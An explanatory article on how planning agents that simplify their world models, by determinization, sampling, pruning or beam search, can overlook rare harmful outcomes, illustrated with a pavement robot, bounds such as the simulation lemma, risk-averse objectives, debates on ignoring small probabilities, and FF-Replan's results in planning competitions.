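# How Simplified World Models Create Safety Blind Spots in Planning Agents

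## What a planner leaves out when it simplifies its world model

A planning agent, such as a delivery robot or the software that steers a car, chooses actions by predicting their results. Whatever it uses to make these predictions is its world model, which engineers may write by hand or a program may learn from data. The planner runs candidate actions through the model, scores the predicted results and picks the action with the best score. An outcome that the model lacks, or that the planner skips to save time, therefore has no effect on the choice, however bad it would be.

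Early planners could often work without modeling uncertainty. Shakey, a research robot of the early 1970s, planned as though each action had one certain result. Kolobov (2013), in *Scalable Methods and Expressive Models for Planning Under Uncertainty*, notes that this was often enough for a supervised robot in a controlled environment. On Mars, however, a rover's engines can fail and firm-looking ground can turn out to be a sand pit, so a planner that leaves out such possibilities may lose the robot.

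### States, actions and expected cost

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical description of a decision problem with uncertain outcomes. It has a set of states (descriptions of the situation at one moment, such as where a robot is and how fast it is moving) and a set of actions. Each action has one or more possible outcomes, each with a probability. Actions also carry rewards or penalties. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

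A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its expected cost is the average total cost over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A rare outcome can dominate that average if its cost is high enough.

When the agent has somewhere to get to, the usual form is the stochastic shortest path problem: an MDP with a start state and one or more goal states, in which the planner looks for the policy that reaches a goal at the lowest expected cost. The Bellman equation defines that lowest cost for every state:

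$$V^*(s) = \min_{a}\Big[\,C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the lowest expected cost of getting from state $s$ to a goal, and it is zero at a goal. $C(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. The sum covers every possible next state, and the minimum selects the action with the lowest expected total cost. Most of the simplifications below drop terms from that sum.

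The stochastic shortest path problem already contains one large simplification. Its standard definition requires at least one policy that reaches the goal with certainty from every state. This excludes dead ends, which are states from which the goal can no longer be reached. Kolobov objects that the requirement rules out catastrophes, such as a robot falling off a ledge and breaking. Much of Kolobov's thesis develops extended versions of the problem that allow dead ends.

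### Why a planner cannot look at everything

Planners simplify their world models to reduce computation, which grows rapidly with lookahead, the number of steps into the future that a planner examines. Suppose an agent has 4 actions with 5 possible outcomes each. It must examine 20 combinations of action and outcome to look one step ahead, 400 to look two steps ahead, and $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion, to look ten steps ahead. A computer that checks a million combinations per second would need almost four months to choose a single move. With only one outcome per action, the count falls to $4^{10}$, about a million, and the same computer finishes in about a second.

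Looking less far ahead also saves time, but it can hide a hazard. *Online Planning*, a chapter of the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022), gives the example of a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. With a lookahead of 10 seconds, the system gives its advice only in the last 10 seconds before a possible collision, which is too late to be safe. A lookahead of 20 seconds is better, and looking beyond 40 seconds brings no further benefit.

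Some ways of reducing computation avoid this problem. Branch and bound, which the same chapter describes, discards an action only after showing that its best possible value is worse than what another action already guarantees. If the bounds are right, the planner chooses the same action a full search would, but in the worst case it also does as much work.

Recent work can slow the growth in computation as a planner looks further ahead, though the planner still works from a sample of possible futures. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) shares one set of sampled futures among many candidate actions, where older planners draw a separate set for each. The paper proves that the amount of sampling can then grow polynomially with the lookahead, while tree-shaped planners can need exponential growth. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the shared futures overlap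 enough with what each action would really lead to.

### A robot that can slide into the street

*Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) gives an example small enough to follow through every kind of simplification. A robot travels along a pavement beside a street. It slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed.

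Suppose the goal lies at the end of a stretch of pavement that has a cost of 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed, and that a slide adds an expected cost of 50. Under the full model, which contains every outcome the designer knows of, the expected cost is $1 + 0.1 \times 50 = 6$ at high speed and $2 + 0.02 \times 50 = 3$ at low speed, so the robot should go slowly.

Determinization keeps only one of an action's possible outcomes, typically the most likely, and the planner treats it as certain. At both speeds the robot will most likely stay on the pavement, so the simplified model leaves out the slide. High speed now has a cost of 1 and low speed a cost of 2, so the robot goes fast. Determinization is the extreme case of what Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call a reduced model. For some actions, a reduced model replaces $\theta(s,a)$, the set of states that action $a$ can lead to from state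 $s$, with a smaller set $\theta'(s,a) \subseteq \theta(s,a)$, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

A planner can instead keep the full model and draw random futures from it, a method called scenario sampling. In the ten-step problem above, two draws per action would cut the count from ten trillion to about one billion. But if an event has probability $r$, $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-r)^n$. Two draws at high speed miss the slide 81% of the time, and ten still miss it 35% of the time. When all the draws miss the slide, high speed again looks like the better choice. This fault appears in some runs but not others, so a short test could easily miss it.

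Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best-scoring partial plans at each step and discards the rest. It can discard the slide even when the model includes it with the right probability. A robot in the street is slightly farther from its goal than one on the pavement, so the branch with the slide scores slightly worse and may be discarded before the search reaches the step at which a car arrives. Discarding a bad outcome is harmful in a way that discarding a bad action is not, because the robot can choose its actions but cannot choose whether it slides.

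A learned model can lack the slide even if nobody decided to remove it. Suppose cautious operators record fifty runs, all at low speed. There is a 36% chance that none of them contains a slide. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) proves that if a rule never appears in the sample, no learning method can recover it from the sample alone, though prior knowledge or a written specification still might. More data of the same sort helps only partly, since even fifty thousand slow runs provide little information about what happens at high speed.

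A model can also lose a hazard that is present in its data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, describes how a model that compresses its observations may keep enough information to predict average reward while discarding what it would need to predict a danger. The planner makes this worse because it searches for the plan the model rates best, and so tends to find the places where the model is too optimistic, which is called model exploitation.

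In all four cases the planner concentrates on futures that are likely, promising or familiar, and the slide is none of these. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, make the same point about a car turning left across traffic. The most likely future may be a clear crossing, but whether it is defensible to accelerate can depend on the possibility of a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle. They accept that simulating every future is neither feasible nor necessary, and focus on which futures to keep when there is room for only a few.

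### What counts as a safety blind spot

A safety blind spot is a harmful outcome that could occur but that the planner's model or search omits, so it cannot affect the choice of action. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) used the term earlier in a related sense, for regions of the state space where an agent makes unexpected errors because its training environment did not match the real world. In its example, a car trained in a driving simulator without ambulances keeps driving when a real ambulance approaches, because it represents situations with and without the ambulance identically. More practice in that simulator would not help. The error there is in how the agent represents its present situation, whereas a planner can represent that situation correctly and still omit what happens next.

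Other faults can put the same robot in the same street, and they need different repairs. The model might predict the slide correctly while the cost function assigns no penalty to being in traffic. The goal is then wrong, and a more detailed world model would not fix it. Or the correct penalty for the slide might be only 5, in which case high speed totals 1.5 and low speed 2.1, so the planner goes fast even with the slide fully counted. That choice may be objectionable, but it does not come from leaving out the risk.

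A hazard that no designer knew of is harder to distinguish from one removed by simplification, because both are missing from the planner's model. But the full model also lacks the unknown hazard, so simplification did not cause the omission, and restoring every deleted outcome and searching every branch would not reveal it. The distinction is somewhat less clear for learned models, which can lack a hazard that every engineer on the project could have named.

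Ma and colleagues propose adding or removing one branch, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the ranking of actions changes. The tester has to specify where the removed branch's probability goes. The ranking flips with a slide cost of 50 but not with a slide cost of 5, so the omission is harmless in the second case. Theory gives the exact conditions under which an omission changes a decision. They also warn against expecting much from better probability estimates, because adjusting the probabilities of outcomes in the model does not address a hazard that the model leaves out.

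### Replanning, and what it takes for granted

Designers who simplify a model expect some plans to fail, and their standard defence is to have the agent replan. The agent follows its plan until something happens that the plan did not cover, then makes a new plan from its current state. FF-Replan, which won the International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004 and prompted much of the interest in reduced models, is a very simple version of this approach. *POrTAL* (2025) says that FF-Replan typically assumes the most likely outcome of each action, computes the shortest plan on that assumption, executes it until it fails, and starts again.

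This often works well. *POrTAL* gives the example of a robot looking for a cup that is probably on a desk. FF-Replan generally sends the robot straight to the desk, even though it could check the kitchen table on the way. If the cup is not on the desk, the robot has to walk back, but the wrong guess has only made its walk longer.

The pavement robot faces a different problem when it slides into the street, because it then has to replan in traffic. A self-driving car has the same problem if it misses a turn and replans in the middle of an intersection. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein observe that existing methods for reduced models assume the agent can safely stop and replan in any state. Their remedy starts by having people mark the states where stopping to deliberate is unsafe, and their benchmark experiments count how often different planners reach such states without a plan.

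Even with unlimited time to think, an agent can replan successfully only if it can still reach the goal. The definition of a stochastic shortest path problem assumes that it always can, but this assumption fails if a truck hits the robot. The outcome also depends on which model the agent replans with. FF-Replan uses the same kind of determinized model every time, so a robot that gets back onto the pavement will choose high speed again. If the chance of sliding is independent on each stretch, the robot has a 65% chance of sliding at least once over ten stretches at high speed, compared with 18% at low speed.

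### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical results show what must happen, but only for planners that meet their assumptions. In benchmarks and simulations, the experimenter usually has the full model and can remove a single outcome to see what changes, though these tests cover only the hazards the experimenter thought to include. Experiments with learned models and language-model agents can reveal omissions that nobody designed, but the cause of a bad choice is harder to identify. Investigations of real failures establish that harm occurred, although Wang and colleagues caution that one cannot tell from a collision alone which part of the system went wrong first.

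## What theory says about ignoring unlikely outcomes

For a choice between two actions, a single inequality settles when leaving out an outcome changes which one the planner picks.

### When an omission changes the choice

Suppose a planner must choose between a fast action and a slow one. The fast action has an ordinary cost lower by $c$, but it is more likely, by a probability $d$, to cause a harm that costs an extra $L$. With everything counted, the fast action comes out ahead by $c - dL$. A planner that leaves out the harm sees only the saving $c$, so it always goes fast. It therefore chooses wrongly exactly when

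$$d \times L > c$$

and each wrong choice costs $dL - c$ on average.

For the pavement robot, $d = 0.1 - 0.02 = 0.08$. When high speed saved 1 unit, leaving out the slide led to the wrong choice if the loss from a slide, $L$, was more than 12.5. If high speed saves 5 units and the chances of sliding stay the same, this threshold rises to $L = 5/0.08 = 62.5$. Leaving out a slide with a loss of 50 then no longer changes the decision, because the robot should go fast anyway. If the loss is 1,000, high speed is worse by 75 units on average, but a planner without the slide in its model still goes fast.

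Only the difference in probability enters the inequality. A planner can therefore ignore a harm that is equally likely under every action, however terrible it is, because it adds the same amount to every total. Such harms are rarer than they seem. Even the risk of lightning depends on the robot's speed, because a slower robot spends longer outdoors.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give an example of a harmless omission. A television shows static in the background of a scene. A model that leaves out the static predicts the agent's observations poorly, yet it gives the right value for every policy. So the amount of detail missing from a model doesn't reliably show how much the omission matters.

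The inequality also shows why a cutoff on probability alone is crude. Deleting every outcome below 1% ignores both $L$ and $c$. A cutoff on probability times $L$ would be better. But to find $L$, the planner has to work out what happens after the outcome, which is the work pruning was meant to avoid. In practice, someone has to supply a rough estimate of $L$ from outside the search.

A probability cutoff can also make a planner too cautious if it falls between the risks of two actions. Suppose a harm counts as a loss of 500 units and has a probability of 1.2% at high speed and 0.6% at low speed. The expected loss is then 6 units at high speed and 3 at low speed, a difference of 3. A 1% cutoff removes the low-speed risk, so the planner calculates a difference of 6. If high speed has a benefit of 5 units, the planner wrongly chooses low speed.

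### How far wrong a predicted value can be

Checking every pair of actions is impractical in a long problem, so theorists bound the total error instead. The standard result is the simulation lemma. It applies to MDPs that weight a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

Suppose pruning removes outcomes with a total probability of at most $\delta$ from each action and rescales the rest. The deleted outcomes lose $\delta$ of probability between them, and the remaining ones gain the same amount. The predicted value of the next state can then be off by at most $\delta$ times the range of values, meaning the gap between the best and the worst state, including the states that the deleted outcomes lead to. That error recurs at every step, with a weight that shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ each time. Adding up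 the series gives, for any fixed policy $\pi$,

$$\left|V^\pi - \hat V^\pi\right| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{1-\gamma}\times \text{range of values}$$

where $V^\pi$ is the policy's true value and $\hat V^\pi$ is its value in the reduced model. The version that Dann and colleagues prove weights each error by how often the policy runs into it, so an omission in a place the policy never visits adds nothing.

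With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the fraction in front of the range is about 0.1, so if state values span 100 units, the prediction is off by at most 10. If we add a state in which a truck has wrecked the robot, with a value of −100,000, the bound rises to about 9,900 units, even though the designer has still deleted only one chance in a thousand. That bound is too large to help choose between routes that differ by 5. To reduce it to 5, the designer could delete no more than about one chance in two million per action, which leaves very little to prune.

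A loose bound does not show that the error is large, and the usual version of this one is looser than it has to be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that its proof lets the model misplace a fresh $\delta$ of probability at every step, which eventually comes to more than all the probability there is. They track how much the true and predicted distributions over states still overlap, and show that the overlap after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\delta)^t$. For rewards between 0 and 1, with the rewards themselves modeled correctly, the error is then at most

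$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the usual bound is 9,990, although no policy can earn more than 1,000. The new bound is 909.

Lobel and Parr construct an example that reaches this bound, so it cannot be lowered without further assumptions. In one version, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the other, it has a probability $\delta$ per step of entering a state with no reward and no exit. Pruning therefore does the most damage when it removes a rare, permanent loss. Even the improved bound allows a loss of 909 out of 1,000, which is most of the reward the agent could have received.

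These bounds limit the gap between one policy's predicted and actual value. Lobel and Parr also bound the loss from using the wrong model to choose a policy. That loss is at most twice the bound for one policy, because the model's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one. If pruning deletes only bad outcomes, no estimate is too low, so the loss is at most the bound for one policy.

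### Small risks that add up

An accident with a probability of 0.001 per step has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in 100 steps, about 63% in 1,000 steps, and more than 99% in 5,000 steps. A planner that ignores outcomes with a probability below 1% leaves this accident out at every step.

Accumulation alone does not reverse the inequality above. If the harm can repeat, a thousand stretches of pavement multiply both the expected harm and the time saved by a thousand. The mistake is to call the risk small after looking at a single step. A designer who judges each step separately can end up disregarding a combined 63% chance of an accident, which they would never do knowingly.

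One compromise is to plan for a limited number of surprises. *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* (2017) divides each action's outcomes into primary outcomes, which the planner always considers, and exceptions, which it considers only until $k$ of them have occurred along a given future. Determinization is the case with one primary outcome and $k = 0$. If the pavement robot drives ten stretches at high speed, a planner with $k = 1$ accounts for a first slide but treats any later slide as impossible. It therefore counts 0.65 slides on average, when the true average is 1. This is much better than determinization, which counts none. A larger $k$ brings the figure closer to the truth but requires more computation.

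The effect of a cutoff also depends on how finely the designer divides up the outcomes. Suppose an action has one harmless outcome with a probability of 50% and 100 other outcomes with a probability of 0.5% each. A 1% cutoff deletes all 100 of the unlikely outcomes, and rescaling then raises the harmless outcome's probability to 100%.

Making the pavement robot's map more accurate can cause this. On a coarse map, "slides into the street" is one outcome with a probability of 10% at high speed, so a 1% cutoff keeps it. If an engineer divides the street into 20 patches and the robot is equally likely to land in each, the slide becomes 20 outcomes with a probability of 0.5% each. The same cutoff removes them all, even though the robot is still just as likely to slide into the street.

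Designers can largely avoid this by limiting the total probability they delete from each action, which is the $\delta$ in the bound. But this limit doesn't depend on how bad the deleted outcomes are. Determinization has no such limit, since it keeps one outcome regardless of the total probability of the others.

### Dead ends

Replanning works by keeping $L$ small. A robot that guesses wrong about where a cup is only has to walk back, so $d \times L$ rarely exceeds the time saved by guessing. Once the robot is in a dead end, no new plan can help, however good its model is. It needed to choose differently earlier, when its model gave it no reason to.

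Some dead ends are avoidable, meaning that at least one policy is certain to reach the goal from the start. Kolobov shows that, with suitable search methods, a planner with the full model will find such a policy, because every policy that risks a dead end has an infinite expected cost. A planner that has deleted the outcomes leading to the dead end cannot tell the safe policy from the risky one, so it chooses whichever has the lower expected cost in its model.

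If every policy carries some risk of a dead end, then every policy has an infinite expected cost and the usual criterion cannot rank them. Kolobov offers two ways out, each with an example. Someone has an expensive ticket for a concert in another city and must choose between hiring a business jet and taking a regular airline with a connection that might fail. Missing the concert wastes the price of the ticket and nothing more, so the traveler can put a finite penalty $D$ on failure, and will sensibly take the airline. Kolobov builds the penalty into the Bellman equation as a ceiling:

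$$V(s) = \min\Big\{D,\; \min_a\Big[C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Big]\Big\}$$

The ceiling lets the agent give up at a cost of $D$. Otherwise, a state where success is unlikely and costly to pursue could have a higher cost than a dead end.

The other example is a group climbing Mount Everest, where failure may mean death and no finite penalty seems right. Here Kolobov first looks for the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal, then compares their costs, counting only the attempts that succeed.

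Whether pruning can ever be safe depends on which of these criteria is used. With a finite penalty, $L$ is roughly $D$ minus what the rest of the journey would have cost, and the inequality applies as before. Under the Everest criterion, no saving makes up for even a slightly lower chance of success, so any positive cutoff can produce the wrong choice unless the deleted risks are the same for every policy being compared.

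### Why planners pick out flattering errors

So far the planner has chosen between two actions. Real planners compare thousands or millions of plans, and the more they compare, the more likely it is that the top plan scored highest because of a mistake.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even when the estimates have no bias. If three options are all truly worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. The figure rises to about 2 with 30 equally good options and nearly 5 with a million. The effect is smaller for a planner because the plans it compares share many steps, so their errors are not independent.

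Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but more slowly than the original paper reported. In *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007), Smith and Winkler replaced figures that a simulation error had made too low. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. At two standard deviations, the decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.21, not 0.05.

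Pruning makes things worse than this because its errors are systematic. Deleting a harm always makes the action that causes it look better. Imagine 100 routes, of which 95 are safe and cost 10. The other five have an ordinary cost of 9, plus a hazard that adds 20 on average. The model omits the hazard, so it is right about 95% of the routes, but the planner always chooses one of the other five. The predicted cost is 9, but the actual cost averages 29. Choosing a route at random would have a far lower average cost. Dann and colleagues make the same point about learned models, where a single wrong transition is enough to cause this problem if the agent can learn to visit it repeatedly.

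Smith and Winkler propose "disciplined skepticism", which means adjusting each estimate toward what one would have expected beforehand, with larger adjustments for less reliable estimates. This corrects the disappointment, but it doesn't change the order of the estimates if they are all equally unreliable and start from the same expectation. In the example with 100 routes, the adjustment would help only if it treated the estimates for the five hazardous routes as less reliable than the rest, and someone would have to know that from a source other than the model.

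Some planning methods are optimistic even when the model is complete. One family treats planning as statistical inference. Its simplest member, maximum-a-posteriori inference, looks for the single best combination of actions and outcomes. In its basic form, it scores each combination by adding the reward to the logarithm of the outcomes' probability. In the original pavement example, going fast without sliding scores $-1 + \ln 0.9 \approx -1.1$, and going slowly without sliding scores $-2 + \ln 0.98 \approx -2.0$. The planner goes fast, and would do so whether the penalty for sliding were 50 or 50 million, because it in effect treats the outcome as something it can choose. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compares several such methods and finds them adequate only where outcomes are close to certain. The paper's own version picks the best policy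 while averaging over the outcomes, which the agent does not control.

### A complete model can still accept a disaster

If high speed saves 5 units and a slide carries a penalty of 50 units, even a robot with the full model goes fast, and it slides on a tenth of its runs. If that rate is unacceptable, the remedy is to change the objective.

A common alternative is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average over the worst share $\tau$ of outcomes. For a reward $X$ with distribution function $F_X$,

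$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(X)=\frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau F_X^{-1}(u)\,du$$

At $\tau = 1$ this is the ordinary average. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, give the example of an action that always returns 5 and another that returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both average 5, but over the worst tenth of outcomes the first returns 5 and the second returns 0. A planner that stores only an average for each action cannot distinguish them, so Trinh and colleagues' planner stores an estimate of the whole distribution.

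For the pavement robot, the worst outcomes are those with the highest costs. Suppose the ordinary cost is 1 at high speed and 6 at low speed, and $\tau = 0.1$. At high speed, the worst tenth of runs are exactly those with a slide, and each has a cost of 51. At low speed, the worst tenth consists of the 2% of runs that have a slide and another 8% that don't, for an average cost of 16.

| Model and objective | High speed | Low speed | Choice |
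|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, expected cost | 6 | 7 | High |
| Full model, average of the worst tenth | 51 | 16 | Low |
| Slide deleted, either objective | 1 | 6 | High |

CVaR changes the robot's behavior only when the slide is in the model, because without it the worst tenth of high-speed runs looks just like the rest. A risk-averse objective is more sensitive to pruning than an average. Deleting outcomes with a total probability $\delta$ can change the expected cost of a single action by at most $\delta$ times the range of costs, but it can change CVaR by up to $\delta/\tau$ times that range. With $\delta$ and $\tau$ both at 0.1, deleting the slide removes the entire 50 units from CVaR. A team that adopts a cautious objective but keeps its old pruning rule may therefore believe it has protection that it does not have.

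### Whether it is ever rational to ignore a small probability

In the arguments so far, the full model is the standard of correctness, and pruning is an error to keep small. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether that standard is right.

Leonard Savage, the statistician whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave expected utility theory its best-known axioms, thought nobody could apply the theory to everything at once. Taken literally, the theory would require a person to choose a single plan for their whole life, covering every contingency, before deciding whether to go on a picnic. People decide within "small worlds" instead. Each state of a small world combines many states of the full "grand world", and each result, such as a picnic on dry grass, still involves uncertainty. Savage considered a small world adequate if it led to the same preferences as the grand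 world would, but he admitted he had no general method for telling when it did.

Savage's simplification merges outcomes, whereas pruning deletes them. Merging 100 outcomes of 0.5% each gives one outcome with a probability of 50%, and the expected loss stays the same if the merged outcome is assigned their average loss. Pruning the same 100 outcomes removes that 50% from the model, along with the losses. Savage's small worlds therefore support using coarse models, but give much less support to models that omit outcomes.

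Other philosophers defend deleting unlikely outcomes. Much of their motivation comes from the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $2^n$ units if the first heads comes on toss $n$. Each possible length of the game contributes $2^{-n} \times 2^n = 1$ unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay much to play. If a player ignores every outcome less likely than one in a million, 19 possible lengths remain and the game is worth 19 units.

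Nicholas Smith, in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), argues that a rational agent may ignore outcomes below some probability threshold, which can vary from one decision to another. Smith compares this to measurement, where every practical task has a tolerance and no carpenter needs a plank cut to infinite precision. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), argues that averages over a very long run are a poor guide for someone who lives only once and will almost certainly never see the rare outcome. Monton's threshold is about one in two quadrillion, which gives little support to a designer who discards outcomes with a probability below 1%, a cutoff about twenty trillion times higher.

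*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) rejects thresholds altogether. The *de minimis* principle, from risk regulation, holds that people may ignore a risk if it is small enough. Its supporters disagree on whether "small" refers to the probability alone or to the probability times the harm. One of the paper's objections applies to any version that ignores such risks completely. Suppose two playground paints are identical, except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. The principle rates them as equally good, although the safer paint is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. This is the inequality with $c = 0$, where any difference in risk makes the omission a mistake. A defender could use the ignored risks to break ties, but the principle would still favor the dangerous paint if it were slightly cheaper.

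Lundgren and Stefánsson's main objection is that the threshold causes problems whether it is applied locally or globally. Suppose a chemical gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of death, and ten million people live in 10,000 towns of 1,000. Each town has a 0.1% chance of at least one death, which might reasonably count as negligible, but across the whole country at least one death is practically certain. They conclude that applying the threshold locally means treating a sure death as negligible. Applying it globally avoids this, but then a regulator has to consider everyone exposed, now and in future, together with every other chemical that might come into use. Nobody can do that calculation, and the principle no longer saves any effort. This argument divides up the people exposed, while the map example divided up the results of one action, but in both cases whether a fixed threshold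 classifies the same total risk as negligible depends on how that risk is divided.

The most natural reply is that thresholds are meant for agents with limited time, who cannot weigh every outcome. Aven and Seif defended the de minimis principle as a practical way to handle risk. Stefánsson and Lundgren responded to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022). They had already argued in an earlier paper that limited agents are exactly the ones who cannot apply the principle globally.

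Martin Smith, a philosopher at Edinburgh, keeps the idea of a threshold but changes what it measures. People who drive to work routinely ignore the chance of a fatal crash, and Smith thinks this is permissible. On his view, whether a risk can be ignored depends on how abnormal the bad outcome would be, not on how probable it is. This deals with the finer map, because dividing a slide into 20 landing patches makes each one less probable but no more abnormal. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) gave three arguments against the proposal in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* Smith replied in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, which also sketches ways to modify the proposal. Whichever side is right, the proposal is awkward for safety engineering, because many of the accidents that engineers most want to prevent are abnormal.

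A planner is in some ways better placed than the regulator in the dilemma. It usually considers a limited number of steps and starts from a full model, so its designer can add up the probability deleted over a whole task and compare that total with the harm. But the dilemma returns across a fleet. Suppose a company's cutoff makes each robot's planner ignore a one-in-100,000 chance of a fatal collision per trip. No single planner then has a reason to avoid that risk, but if 10,000 robots make 100 trips each, the company should expect about ten fatal collisions.

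## Benchmark experiments with planners that assume one outcome per action

FF-Replan, which relies on determinization, won the first international competition for probabilistic planners in 2004, even though the harm that determinization can hide is unlimited in theory. Later experiments show why FF-Replan did so well and on which problems determinization fails.

### How a determinizing planner works

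Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe two kinds of determinization. Most-likely-outcome determinization is the kind that made the pavement robot go fast.

All-outcomes determinization splits each action into several, one per outcome, and treats each as certain to produce its outcome. "Go fast" becomes "go fast and stay on the pavement" and "go fast and slide into the street", and the planner can use whichever is more helpful. The model now includes the slide, but only as a separate action that the planner can avoid, so the planner picks the first action and the robot still goes fast. *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2019) warns that this method can choose actions that will probably end in catastrophe, because it ignores how likely each outcome is.

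With either kind, FF-Replan passes the simplified problem to FF, a fast planner for problems without uncertainty. FF-Replan records the planned action for each state in the plan and calls FF again only when it reaches a state with no recorded action.

The all-outcomes version guarantees that every action it takes begins some sequence with a non-zero probability of reaching the goal, but a probability of one in a million is enough. Its plans can also rely on an action failing. In a block-stacking problem, for example, a robot hand that tries to pick up a block may drop it on the table. Putting a block on the table normally takes two actions, so FF can save one by planning to drop it. Yoon and colleagues suspect that shortcuts like this explain why FF solved some large block problems faster in the all-outcomes version.

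### The competitions of 2004 and 2006

In the 2004 competition, planners sent each action to a server that simulated the world, drew an outcome and returned the new state. Each planner had 15 minutes to attempt a problem up to 30 times, and its score depended mainly on how many attempts reached the goal. Most entrants were MDP solvers, which reason about probabilities explicitly. The version of FF-Replan that beat them planned as if each action always had its most likely outcome (most-likely-outcome determinization).

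FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 attempts on 12 of the 14 problems about stacking blocks and delivering boxes. On the other two, FF, the planner it uses to make each plan, seems to have run out of time. When something goes wrong in these problems, a block lands on the table or a truck arrives in the wrong city, and FF-Replan can recover by making a new plan.

FF-Replan did much worse on problems with dead ends. In a problem where putting down a block could set off an explosion, it succeeded in 3 of 30 attempts, though no other entrant in the competition succeeded once. In a driving problem where the car could get a flat tire with no spare available, it succeeded in 7 of 30 attempts, while one MDP solver succeeded in all 30.

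A second version of the driving problem was similar to the first, except that the driver could call for a spare tire at a penalty, which makes the comparison almost a controlled experiment. FF-Replan's success rate rose from 7 out of 30 to 30 out of 30. It ignored the possibility of flat tires in both versions, but in the second it could recover from them. A run still counted as a success if the car got a flat and called for a spare, so the perfect score does not mean that FF-Replan avoided flat tires.

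Nobody entered FF-Replan in the 2006 competition, so Yoon and colleagues ran it on the 135 problems, which covered nine domains (families of similar problems). Averaged over the domains, the all-outcomes version reached the goal in 77% of attempts, compared with 54% for FPG, the official winner. The most-likely-outcome version, which had won in 2004, averaged 41% and never reached the goal in three domains.

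A planner that assumes one outcome per action can fail without causing an accident. In a 2004 air-travel problem, each step of a journey had only a very small chance of completing on any one try, so the most likely result was that nothing happened. With only that outcome in its model, FF could find no plan and failed all 30 attempts, while the all-outcomes version succeeded in all 30. Omitting a good outcome, as here, can leave an agent stuck. Omitting a bad one can make it reckless, and a success rate alone does not show which of these problems an agent has.

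Five of the 2006 domains had dead ends, and the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan had the highest success rate in three of them. Yoon and colleagues examined the problems and concluded that the results were strong because the problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty, rather than because dead ends matter less than the theory suggests. The exploding-block problems were much easier than those of 2004, and a planner could usually ignore the explosion and still succeed. In the tire domain, where FF-Replan succeeded 82% of the time, many problems required no careful choice of route, and the planner seemed simply to have been lucky on those that did. Yoon and colleagues suggested that organizers use a replanner when designing some future problems to make sure it does badly on them.

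### Which problems need probabilities

FF-Replan's success led some people to suggest that replanning might be enough for probabilistic planning in general. Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, replied by defining a class of problems they called "probabilistically interesting", in which determinization throws away information that the planner needs. The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* explains their conditions informally:

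- There is more than one path from the start to the goal.
- The agent's choice of action, and not luck alone, affects which path it follows.
- Somewhere on a path to the goal, the agent can choose between two actions that differ in their probability of leading to a dead end, and either action leaves some chance of success.

The third condition matters most. In the inequality from the theory, it means that $d$ is above zero and replanning cannot reduce $L$. Ordinary block stacking doesn't meet this condition because a dropped block never puts the goal out of reach. The pavement robot meets it if a slide can end under a truck.

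Little and Thiebaux's simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after their ladder has fallen. If they call for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. If they climb down without it, they have a 40% chance of falling and breaking their neck. Most-likely-outcome determinization deletes the fall, so the planner takes the shorter plan and climbs down. All-outcomes determinization keeps the fall as a separate action that the planner has no reason to use, so the planner also climbs down.

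A third version solves this problem correctly. It splits each action into one action per outcome and gives an outcome with probability $p$ a cost of $-\ln p$. A successful climb then has a cost of $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$, while calling for help has a cost of 0 because it always works. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total cost is the single most probable sequence of events that reaches the goal.

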